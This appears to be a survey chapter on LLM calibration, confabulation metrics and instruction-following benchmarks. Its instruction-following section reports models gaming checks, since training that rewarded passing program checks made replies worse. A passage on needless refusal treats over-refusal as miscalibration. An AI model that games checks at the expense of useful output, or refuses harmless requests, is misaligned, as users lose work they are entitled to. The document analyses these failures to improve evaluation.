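Models can be overconfident on one test and underconfident on another. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues report results for 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. Nearly all of them were underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension, where they did well.

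Psychologists have long observed this "hard-easy effect" in people. One explanation is that difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence. In an extreme case, a model that gives 80% confidence on every test will look overconfident on a test where it gets 60% right and underconfident on one where it gets 95% right.

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary the difficulty of questions and little else, because different tests usually differ in other ways too. LifeEval gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model predicts the age at death and states its confidence that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables provide the true probability, so the researchers know the right confidence for every question. That confidence is often low, since even the best possible predictions would be right only 56.8% of the time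 on average.

When the prediction had to be within one year, the models gave an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. Across the whole test, the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six models. The reasoning models also adjusted their confidence much more closely to the difficulty of the question.

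Difficulty may explain much of the overconfidence on open conjectures, which are extremely hard. On easy material, a model from the same family looked well calibrated. For *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Sánchez gave several models a quiz about charts, with 102 graded answers per model. GPT-5.6 Sol got 97.1% right with an average confidence of 97.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same average confidence, 97.8%, but got only 84.3% right. Claude Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol but underconfident, with an average confidence of 89.3%. These averages can hide overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out, but they show that models with the same stated confidence can differ in accuracy.

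### Base models and post-training

The way LLMs learn gives some reason to expect them to be well calibrated before post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and factual questions, in over 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style. They measured a model's confidence by how much its sampled answers agreed. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a single phrase or a full sentence. Small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

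The proposed explanation is based on log loss, which pre-training is designed to reduce. Suppose that when 70% of a model's answers agree, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. Making every wording of that answer less likely would then reduce the model's log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They also argue that pre-training will make such improvements if they are easy to learn. This argument is partly conjecture, although their experiments support it.

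An improvement is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to give a particular answer. It can often do this for a simple factual question, but it usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before working through it. In that case, the theory no longer gives a reason to expect good calibration.

In the experiments, base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. The most common answer was almost always right, but it often had far fewer than 100% of the votes. This underconfidence is partly due to the definition, which compares the winning answer's share of the votes with how often that answer is right. If the right answer gets 70% of the votes on every question, the winning answer is always right, so a confidence of 70% is too low. But a user who receives just one of those answers will get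 the right one 70% of the time.

Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence, but the effect depends on the type of training. In a comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models, the base model and a version trained further on example responses were fairly well calibrated, while a version that also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses was much worse. Training on examples still reduces log loss, but training on preferences has a different objective that doesn't directly reward accurate probabilities. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" may add to the problem by rewarding confident guesses.

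### Rewarding good confidence

Developers can also make calibration a goal of post-training. One method gives the model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that number and the model's stated confidence. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 with the same confidence, but −0.04 with a confidence of 0.2.

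Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, used this method on the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B. Training lowered the model's ECE but didn't raise its AUROC. Before training, fewer than 5% of its responses had a confidence below 0.5, even though many were wrong. Since the model learns only from the confidence values it generates, it had few chances to learn when a low one would earn a better reward. Its confidence mostly shifted between a few high values, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy but didn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

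Wang and colleagues first train the model on examples with a wide range of confidence values. They ask each question 50 times and set the target confidence for each response halfway between the question's overall success rate and that response's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model answers a question correctly 30 times, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one. Adding this stage to five confidence-training methods improved both calibration and discrimination, while accuracy stayed about the same.

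### Why newer agents can look better calibrated

By contrast, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) find in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents and asked for a confidence score after each task. AUROC also generally improved on customer service tasks, but on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, it improved little and fell for some of the newest models.

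This is compatible with the finding that post-training can harm calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among answers in base and post-trained models, while Rabanser and colleagues measured stated confidence in older and newer products. Post-training could make agreement less reliable even as developers get better at training models to report a sensible confidence number. Rabanser and colleagues think the improvement may come from deliberate training.

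Better calibration could also come from higher accuracy alone. Suppose two agents always report 90% confidence, but the older one succeeds on 60% of tasks and the newer one on 85%. The ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.05, but the AUROC is 0.5 for both, because each agent's confidence is the same whether it succeeds or fails. This would fit the GAIA results, where calibration improved and discrimination didn't, though the study didn't separate the two explanations.

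The conjecture test differs in timing as well as difficulty. The mathematician's assistant had to predict whether it would succeed before starting, while the agents rated their work after seeing evidence such as whether a search returned anything useful.

Errors in the test can also look like overconfidence. Earlier researchers had found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer service benchmark. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and is rightly confident is scored as confident but wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 sound tasks, calibration improved for many agents.

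Whether ECE or AUROC matters more depends on the decision. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it uses only the ranking of the confidence scores, not their values. But if a team has time to check only 50 of 1,000 answers, a good ranking is enough, because the team only needs to know which answers are most likely to be wrong. If a shop wants its assistant to issue a refund only when that decision is at least 95% likely to be right, the score itself has to be reliable.

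### What developers publish

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration figures in the technical reports and model cards of nine model families: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. They found none, although the documents contain results on dozens of other tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had included calibration and documented how training on human feedback affected it, but later releases didn't.

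They describe the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. It also leaves out several newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are covered in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September. The review is therefore good evidence that the documents it covers commonly omit calibration, but not that every current developer does.

Calibration takes little extra work to measure, so leaving it out is hard to justify on those grounds. Calculating ECE requires only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong judgment for each answer, and most benchmarks already supply the judgment. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to include a calibration score and reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw. They accept that this isn't yet practical for essays, summaries and other open-ended text, where it is unclear what counts as a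 correct answer.

If leaderboards add such a column, ECE alone would be a poor choice, because a developer could get a nearly perfect score by having the model report its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. That confidence would not help users decide which answers to check. Publishing AUROC as well would reveal this, because a constant confidence always scores 0.5.

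## Confabulation: false statements presented as fact

A language model confabulates when it presents false or unsupported content as if it were true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Most researchers call confabulation "hallucination". Tests for it count the false statements a model makes, and many also record whether the model declined to answer when it lacked the information. Calibration tests instead compare a model's confidence with its accuracy.

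### What counts as confabulation

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines confabulation as confidently presenting erroneous or false content. The definition also covers output that diverges from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts an earlier statement in the same context. By this definition, a report that gives two different sizes for the same market counts as confabulation as well as incoherence.

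In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it can change with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used to pick each token. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The researchers exclude false statements that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data, because these have a different cause.

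Researchers also distinguish statements that contradict real-world facts from statements that contradict a source the user supplied. The difference matters when the source is wrong, such as when a model has to summarise a company history that gives the wrong founding year. The table shows how the definitions apply to this case and two others.

| Output | False about the world? | Unfaithful to the source? | Confabulation for NIST? | For Farquhar and colleagues? |
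|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different wrong birthday on each run | Yes | No source | Yes | Yes |
| The same popular myth on each run | Yes | No source | Yes | No |
| A summary that repeats the wrong founding year | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A summary that silently corrects the year | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Under a literal reading of NIST's definition, the summary is a confabulation whether it repeats the error or corrects it. That may be acceptable in a general list of risks, but a tester has to decide which summary to mark wrong.

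A classifier's errors are simpler under all of these definitions. When a spam filter makes a factual error, it picks the wrong one of two labels. An LLM can make several false statements in one answer, including some that nobody asked for, and NIST notes that it may add invented citations or reasoning to support them. A trained classifier normally gives the same label every time for the same input, so its errors aren't arbitrary in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. A filter's label is its only claim about a message, so being unfaithful to the message is the same as being wrong.

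### Checking a summary against its source

To test whether a summary is faithful, a person or a model compares it with the source document, without needing to know whether the source is true. They split the summary into statements and decide whether the source supports each one, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The score is the share of statements that the source supports. A model can make these decisions by checking entailment, which is whether one statement follows from another.

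Suppose a shop's policy reads: "Customers may return unopened items within 30 days. Refunds take up to five working days." A model's summary contains three statements:

| Statement in the summary | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Customers have 30 days to return unopened items | Supported |
| Refunds take up to ten working days | Contradicted |
| The shop pays for return postage | Not mentioned |

The summary scores one out of three, or two out of three if the tester counts only contradictions as errors. The stricter score is probably better, since the shop may never have agreed to pay for postage. Neither score measures omissions, so a summary that mentioned only the five-day refund would get a perfect score despite leaving out the deadline for returns.

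Sánchez ran a larger test in which models had to answer questions using a folder of financial documents, all written for the test so that every fact had a known origin. Six models each answered 41 questions three times. In the "clean" condition, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the "buried" condition it also held many others. If a model used up its search allowance, the software forced it to answer. The table shows results for four of the models as percentages of their answers.

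| Model | Wrong, clean | Wrong, buried | Wrong and unforced, buried | Forced, buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 10.6% | 22.1% | 5.7% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 10.6% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.1% | 21.1% | 9.8% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.8% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 0% |

All six models gave more wrong answers when the folder contained extra documents, although GPT-5.6 Sol's increase is too small to mean much with 41 questions. Claude Fable 5's overall share of wrong answers doubled, even though its rate on Sánchez's main error measure fell from 10.6% to 5.7%. That measure excludes answers the software forced, which made up more than half of Claude Fable 5's answers when the extra documents were present.

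A wrong answer in this test isn't always a confabulation. The model may have failed to find the right document or misread it, or the grader may have rejected a valid answer. Sánchez therefore recommends tracing every statement to the evidence that supports it. In one case from real use, Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables of numbers together with invented claims about what lay behind them, so a tester who checked only the numbers would have passed the answer. A single case doesn't show how often this happens.

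### Splitting a long answer into claims

When an essay or biography has no single source to compare it with, the tester can extract each factual claim, look for evidence about it elsewhere, and report the share that are true.

The share of claims that are true can make a long answer seem safer than it is. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being true, an answer with 40 claims has only about a 45% chance of containing no false ones. Shorter answers can also raise a model's score, since an answer with only two obvious facts scores 100%. Reporting the number of true claims as well makes this visible.

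The result also depends on how the tester splits the text into claims. "The agency approved the drug in 2019 for adults" could be one claim or two. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 0% as one claim and 50% as two. Each claim has to make sense alone, so the tester must replace words like "she" and "it" with what they refer to.

In a small study, Farquhar and colleagues tested whether they could find false claims by GPT-4 without looking anything up. They had the model write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Software extracted 150 claims from the biographies, and people marked each as true or false. The researchers then checked their results against these labels.

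### Semantic entropy

Their method, semantic entropy, relies on a model's tendency to give inconsistent answers when it doesn't know something. It measures how widely the meanings of a model's answers vary, and works as follows for a short question:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question.
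3. Calculate the share of answers $p_k$ in each group $k$, and from these the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose the ten answers fall into three meanings, with six, three and one answers. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

$$H = 0.6 \times 0.511 + 0.3 \times 1.204 + 0.1 \times 2.303 \approx 0.90$$

The entropy is in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms. It ranges from 0, when all ten answers mean the same thing, to about 2.30, when all ten have different meanings. A result of 0.90 is equivalent to about two and a half equally common meanings.

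Entropy differs from semantic confidence, the share of answers in the largest group, because it also depends on how the remaining answers are spread. If the other four answers all had different meanings, the largest group would still hold 60% of the answers, but the entropy would rise to 1.23.

The calculation above uses only counts, so it works with models whose providers don't return token probabilities. The researchers' main version weights answers by their probabilities, but the two versions performed about equally well.

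Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on general knowledge, life sciences and simple mathematics, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. Across 30 combinations of model and task, its average AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.790, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy calculated without grouping by meaning scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. These models are now old, so the numbers may not apply to current models.

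For the biographies, the researchers generated questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers calculated the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. They averaged the entropy across questions to score each claim. These scores predicted false claims better than asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true.

But semantic entropy only measures whether a model's answers agree in meaning. If a model repeats the same myth ten times, the entropy is 0 and the method misses the error. It can also flag correct answers as uncertain. Asked when a British television service was launched, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the software put these in different groups.

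The method also requires ten answers and many comparisons for each question. But it needs no answer key, so a product can use it on new questions and, when the entropy is high, withhold the answer or search for more information.

### Short questions and the option not to answer

Confabulations are easiest to count in answers to short factual questions, because a question about a date or a name usually has one right answer. In tests such as OpenAI's SimpleQA, the model may decline to answer, and the grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

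*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test of this kind from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models. An LLM agent wrote the test's 6,000 questions from authoritative sources. They cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models being tested had no search tools and were told to answer only if confident, because declining was better than being wrong.

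Another model graded the answers using four categories. For a question about the energy content of a type of coal product, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 partially correct and 28.0 incorrect. "I'm not certain of the exact value" counts as not attempted.

If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the test's two main measures of reliability are

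$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model guessed wrong instead of declining or giving a partial answer. It is easy to mistake this for the share of all answers that are false. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, makes this mistake, but the figures it gives for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of the same total.

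The invented counts below show how a more accurate model can score worse. Each model answers 100 questions, with no partially correct answers.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50% | 80% | 10 |
| B | 40 | 15 | 45 | 40% | 25% | 25 |
| C | 70 | 12 | 18 | 70% | 40% | 58 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

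Model A is more accurate than model B but does worse on the other two measures because it guesses on most of the questions it can't answer. Model C gives fewer wrong answers than model B but has a higher hallucination rate, because the rate is calculated over only the 30 questions it didn't answer correctly. Model D has a hallucination rate of 0% because it declines every question. On one results page from mid-2026, Artificial Analysis lists MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. It probably did this by declining nearly every question it couldn't answer, rather than by answering many questions correctly.

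The index has a similar weakness. Only three of the 36 models in the original test scored above 0, so a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 4.8, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 had higher accuracy.

A model with a fairly low hallucination rate can still be wrong more often than right when it answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions.

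The two measures can also rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.5 had an accuracy of 43% and a hallucination rate of 58%, so it answered about 33% of all questions wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered about 40% wrongly. Claude has the lower hallucination rate, but Gemini has the higher index, at about 14 compared with 10. The index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and Claude would overtake Gemini if the penalty were more than about 1.5 points.

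### Results from 2026

The most accurate model doesn't always have the lowest hallucination rate. On a results page from spring 2026, Artificial Analysis lists GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 as the model with the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how many false answers a model gives. A model that gets 60% of questions right could get anywhere from none to 40% wrong, depending on how often it guesses instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 17 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, but that ranking alone doesn't show which model gave more false answers.

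The tendency to guess can also change quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Both figures are for maximum effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. This suggests that developers can make a model guess much less without teaching it many more facts.

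Comparisons over longer periods need more care because the test has changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. The questions are deliberately difficult and models can't look anything up, so the rates are probably much higher than they would be in everyday use with a search tool.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

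Kalai and colleagues explain confabulation in two parts, one for each stage of training. The first part links a model's false statements to the errors of a classifier. Imagine a classifier that has to label statements as valid or erroneous, tested on an equal mix of both. Any language model can do this job if we label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The researchers prove that

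$$\text{rate of generated errors} \geq 2 \times \text{classifier's error rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which pre-training tends to make small. If false statements greatly outnumber true ones and the classifier mislabels 10% of statements, the model will generate errors at least about 20% of the time.

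Birthdays are a good example because no pattern connects a person to a date. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the researchers expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. They use the share of facts that appear only once to estimate the share the model hasn't seen at all.

This limit applies to base models. A developer could avoid confabulation entirely with a system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know". The second part of the argument is about why post-training doesn't make models say "I don't know" more often.

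Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and declining earns none, so a model scores best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for declining. The exception, WildBench, has a model grade answers on a scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer with invented content. Developers who train their models to do well on such tests will therefore encourage guessing.

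### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns none. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is

$$\frac{0.75}{1-0.75} = 3$$

If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

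$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 0.75. At 90% confidence, the model can expect to gain 0.6 points by answering, and at 60% it can expect to lose 0.6. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile above 67%.)

Several exams for people have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. The Omniscience Index has a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%, but the original instructions told models to answer only if confident. Kalai and colleagues argue that the threshold should be explicit. Otherwise a cautious model and a bold one may differ only in how they interpret the instructions.

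One objection is that no single threshold is right for everyone, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film title. Kalai and colleagues accept that matching the penalty to real harm is impractical. They consider an arbitrary threshold acceptable as long as the prompt states it. A test could also use several thresholds.

Another objection is that guessing is sometimes useful. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its test, it distinguished factual questions from programming, where an attempt that might fail can still be worth making. Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, want to add confidence thresholds to SWE-bench, a test of fixing software faults. Whether that makes sense depends on whether anyone will check the work. If a developer's own tests catch a bad fix within seconds, a failed attempt does little harm, but if nobody checks, it could cause a fault in a live product.

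The penalty also helps only as far as a model can estimate how likely its answers are to be correct. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will keep answering at a threshold of 0.75 and lose 0.6 points per question on average. That loss still gives its developer a reason to improve the model's calibration, which ordinary grading does not.

The argument shows that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but its main weakness is that it doesn't show how much less models would confabulate if the grading changed. Kalai and colleagues say that only changing the main benchmarks can solve the problem. OpenAI's progress between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra suggests otherwise, because right-or-wrong grading is still in use. Artificial Analysis, for instance, uses it for HLE-Diamond, another test in its index. But the same index also gives credit for a low hallucination rate,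 so a change in incentives may have contributed to that progress.

Artificial Analysis gives factual accuracy a weight of 10% and a low hallucination rate a weight of 5% in its index of overall model ability. These weights also imply a confidence threshold for answering. If a model has half the questions right and none wrong, answering one more raises its expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. If it has 80% right and none wrong, the threshold rises to about 71%, because each wrong answer raises the hallucination rate more when fewer questions remain.

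Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want calibration scores reported beside every benchmark result, and they consider this compatible with the proposed penalty for wrong answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already proposed changing the training reward instead, so that it also depends on how accurately the model states its confidence. They report that this improves both accuracy and calibration, while a simple right-or-wrong reward can lead to more incorrect answers on other kinds of tasks. The new reward would complement the penalty, because a model trained with it would be better able to judge when a guess is worth the risk.

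### Confabulation and miscalibration

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, make a broader claim. They argue that confabulation, overly uniform output and needless refusal are all forms of miscalibration, because in each case something about the model fails to match a target:

| Failure | What is miscalibrated | What it should match |
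|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | The model's confidence in a claim | How often such claims are correct |
| Uniform output | The spread of its answers | A reference, such as the variety of human answers |
| Needless refusal | Its estimate that a request is harmful | How likely the request really is to cause harm |

The claim is only partly right for confabulation, because a calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time. If a model gives 100 answers, each with 40% confidence, and 40 are right, it is perfectly calibrated but has made 60 false statements. These are confabulations only if the model's output presents them as fact without indicating the low confidence.

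*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of pre-training, showing that a base model that predicts text well should produce some false facts. Suppose a model gives three possible birthdays probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and these match the true chances. If it picks a date at random according to these probabilities, it will be right 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time and wrong 62%. Accurate probabilities therefore don't prevent false statements. This result doesn't contradict Hu and colleagues, who are concerned with confidence in a claim rather than the probability of a text.

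Repetitive output fits the definition well when the prompt specifies the right distribution. For example, Hu and colleagues note that GPT-4o may answer "7" over 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, which a tester can compare with the correct 10%. But short stories have no correct amount of variety, so the tester has to choose a reference, such as stories by a particular group of writers, and the score depends on that choice. Always writing the same good story would be dull, but it wouldn't necessarily show overconfidence.

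A model can refuse needlessly because it is miscalibrated, for example when it overestimates the danger of a harmless question because it contains the word "kill". But a perfectly calibrated model can also refuse needlessly if its threshold for refusal is low. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 similar requests are malicious, and the model correctly estimates a 2% chance of harm for each. If its developer has set it to refuse anything above 1%, it will refuse all 1,000 requests, including the 980 innocent ones. Whether that threshold is too strict depends on how serious the harm would be.

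Hu and colleagues describe their framework as "diagnostic rather than causal" and say that miscalibration isn't the only root cause. Yet in answering the objection that the failures are separate problems, they call existing remedies "patches, not cures" and say that lasting progress requires "targeting this root". The first position is much easier to defend. Comparing what a model produces with what it should produce is useful for designing tests, but it doesn't show that the failures have one cause or that one remedy would work for all of them.

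Temperature scaling can improve a model's calibration without changing which answer ranks highest. If the model always gives its top answer, it will make the same false statements as before, and its answers will be just as uniform. Better calibration reduces confabulation only if the model or the product around it uses the new confidence scores.

For example, suppose a calibrated model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and 50 with 30% confidence. On average, 40 of the 100 will be false. If the product withholds the less confident half, users will see only 5 false answers but will miss 15 correct ones.

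## Controllability: whether the model does what it is told

A confabulation test that tells a model to answer only if it is confident also tests whether the model follows instructions. Following instructions is part of controllability, which is how far people can determine what a model does, by instruction or by intervention. Lewis and colleagues list controllability among the LLM properties from their survey without defining it. The one respondent who named it could have meant any of three things:

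| Meaning | In a shop's chat assistant | In a spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction following:** the output obeys instructions on format, length, style and scope | The assistant keeps replies under 100 words because its system prompt says so | The user moves the threshold |
| **Bounded design:** the software lets the model act only within set steps | The assistant can't issue a refund above $50, whatever it writes | The filter can only label a message, and the mail program decides where to put it |
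| **Intervention:** a person can correct or stop the system while it is running | A member of staff takes over the chat | The user rescues a message from the spam folder or turns the filter off |

A threshold is a dependable control. Raising it can't make the filter flag more messages, because the software only compares each score with the threshold. The team can also use a labelled test set to estimate how a new threshold would affect precision and recall before adopting it.

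Instructions in a prompt can be unreliable. "Be more careful with refunds" might have no effect, or it might make the assistant refuse to discuss refunds at all. Instruction following is therefore a particular concern for LLMs, but the ability to intervene matters for classifiers too. For example, a bank needs to be able to stop a classifier that has started blocking legitimate payments.

### Instructions that a program can check

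The simplest tests give a model a task with an instruction that a short program can check. For example, a word counter can check whether the model followed an instruction to write fewer than 400 words. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, has about 540 prompts with 25 types of instruction, including ones on length, keywords and format. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) points out that such checks are reproducible and work on a large scale because they don't need a model judge.

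IFEval soon became too easy. According to *The Compliance Gap* (2026), leading models at first failed 20–40% of its formatting instructions. But *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 many models scored over 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Some developers had trained their models for the test. The Nemotron-4 340B technical report, for example, describes making training data from IFEval's list of instruction types.

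Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether models can follow unfamiliar instructions. Its 300 prompts combine unpublished requests from real chatbot users with 58 new types of instruction, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored below 50%. With 300 prompts, the Wilson interval for a score of 50% runs from about 44% to 56%, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

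The researchers attribute the gap between scores on the two benchmarks to overfitting, meaning that models had learned IFEval's 25 types of instruction rather than a general skill. However, they deliberately chose difficult instructions for IFBench, so even a model that had never seen IFEval would probably score lower on IFBench.

Another of their experiments is better evidence of narrow learning. They trained a model on instructions such as "use at most 30 sentences", with limits always between 20 and 40, then tested it with limits between 1 and 20. It did worse than a model whose training had included the lower limits. The test was the same for both models, so the difficulty of the instructions can't explain the difference.

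These results are for models from 2025. *ComplexIF* (November 2026) introduces a harder test, which combines several instructions per request with multi-turn conversations. It evaluates 14 proprietary and open-weight models and concludes that the benchmark "remains far from solved".

### Scoring one instruction or all of them

If a prompt contains several instructions, testers can score each instruction separately or give credit only when the model follows all of them. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports both scores for IFEval and IFBench. They can differ a lot. If a model follows each of three instructions 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will follow all three in

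$$0.9^3 = 0.729$$

or about 73% of its replies.

Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It would be 70% if the model never broke more than one instruction in the same reply, and 90% if it always broke all three together.

The score per prompt is usually closer to what a user cares about, since a product description of the right length is useless if it is in the wrong language. The score per instruction is better for finding what to fix. IFEval has up to three instructions per prompt and IFBench up to two, while a company's system prompt may have twenty. If a model follows each instruction 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all twenty in only 12% of replies. To follow all twenty in 90% of replies, it would need to follow each one about 99.5% of the time.

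Testers also have to decide how forgiving the checker should be. Suppose the instruction is to write only in lower case, and the model puts "Sure! Here is your poem:" above a poem that complies. IFEval's strict scoring counts this reply as a failure. Its loose scoring also checks versions of the reply with the first or last line and some formatting removed, so the reply passes. Loose scoring is reasonable if a person will read the reply, but the extra line could be a real fault if a program will.

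### Whether checkable instructions represent real requests

Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about ordinary use from these tests. Pyatkin and colleagues argue that users often add such instructions to their prompts, and some of IFBench's instructions came from users outside the research team. But they kept only instructions that a program could easily check, and they acknowledge that not every user instruction can be checked this way.

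*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) argues for rubrics written by experts, who break a task into small criteria that cover both what the user asked for and what the user evidently wanted. If a shop asks for a 100-word apology to a customer, a program can count the words. A rubric can also cover whether the apology admits the mistake and says what the shop will do about it. *ComplexIF* uses both methods. A program checks the format instructions in one half of the benchmark, and a model judge checks the instructions about meaning in the other half.

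The strongest evidence against relying on program checks alone comes from Pyatkin and colleagues' own training experiments. They rewarded an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 whenever its output passed the checks:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general quality of replies, graded by a model) | 33.5 | 21.3 |

Training that rewarded the model for following checkable instructions made it much better at following them, but the quality of its replies fell. In the researchers' example, a user asks for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice. Most models break that rule to write a usable recipe, but models trained this way tend to follow it even if the recipe suffers. They are rewarded for this because the checks don't cover whether the recipe works.

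A high score on IFBench shows that a model can be precise, but it is weak evidence that the model's replies are useful. Program checks are still valuable because precision matters a great deal when other software has to read the output. Rubrics take expert time to write, and the judge may apply them wrongly. A team with the resources for both should probably use program checks for whatever a program can settle and a judge for the rest.

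### Instructions that apply to a whole conversation

Some instructions apply to every reply, such as "never give legal advice". Even a small failure rate matters because the chance of at least one violation grows as the conversation gets longer, as it did for the narrators of interactive stories. An average over all replies would hide this, so it helps to record how many conversations had no violations and when the first violation happened in the others.

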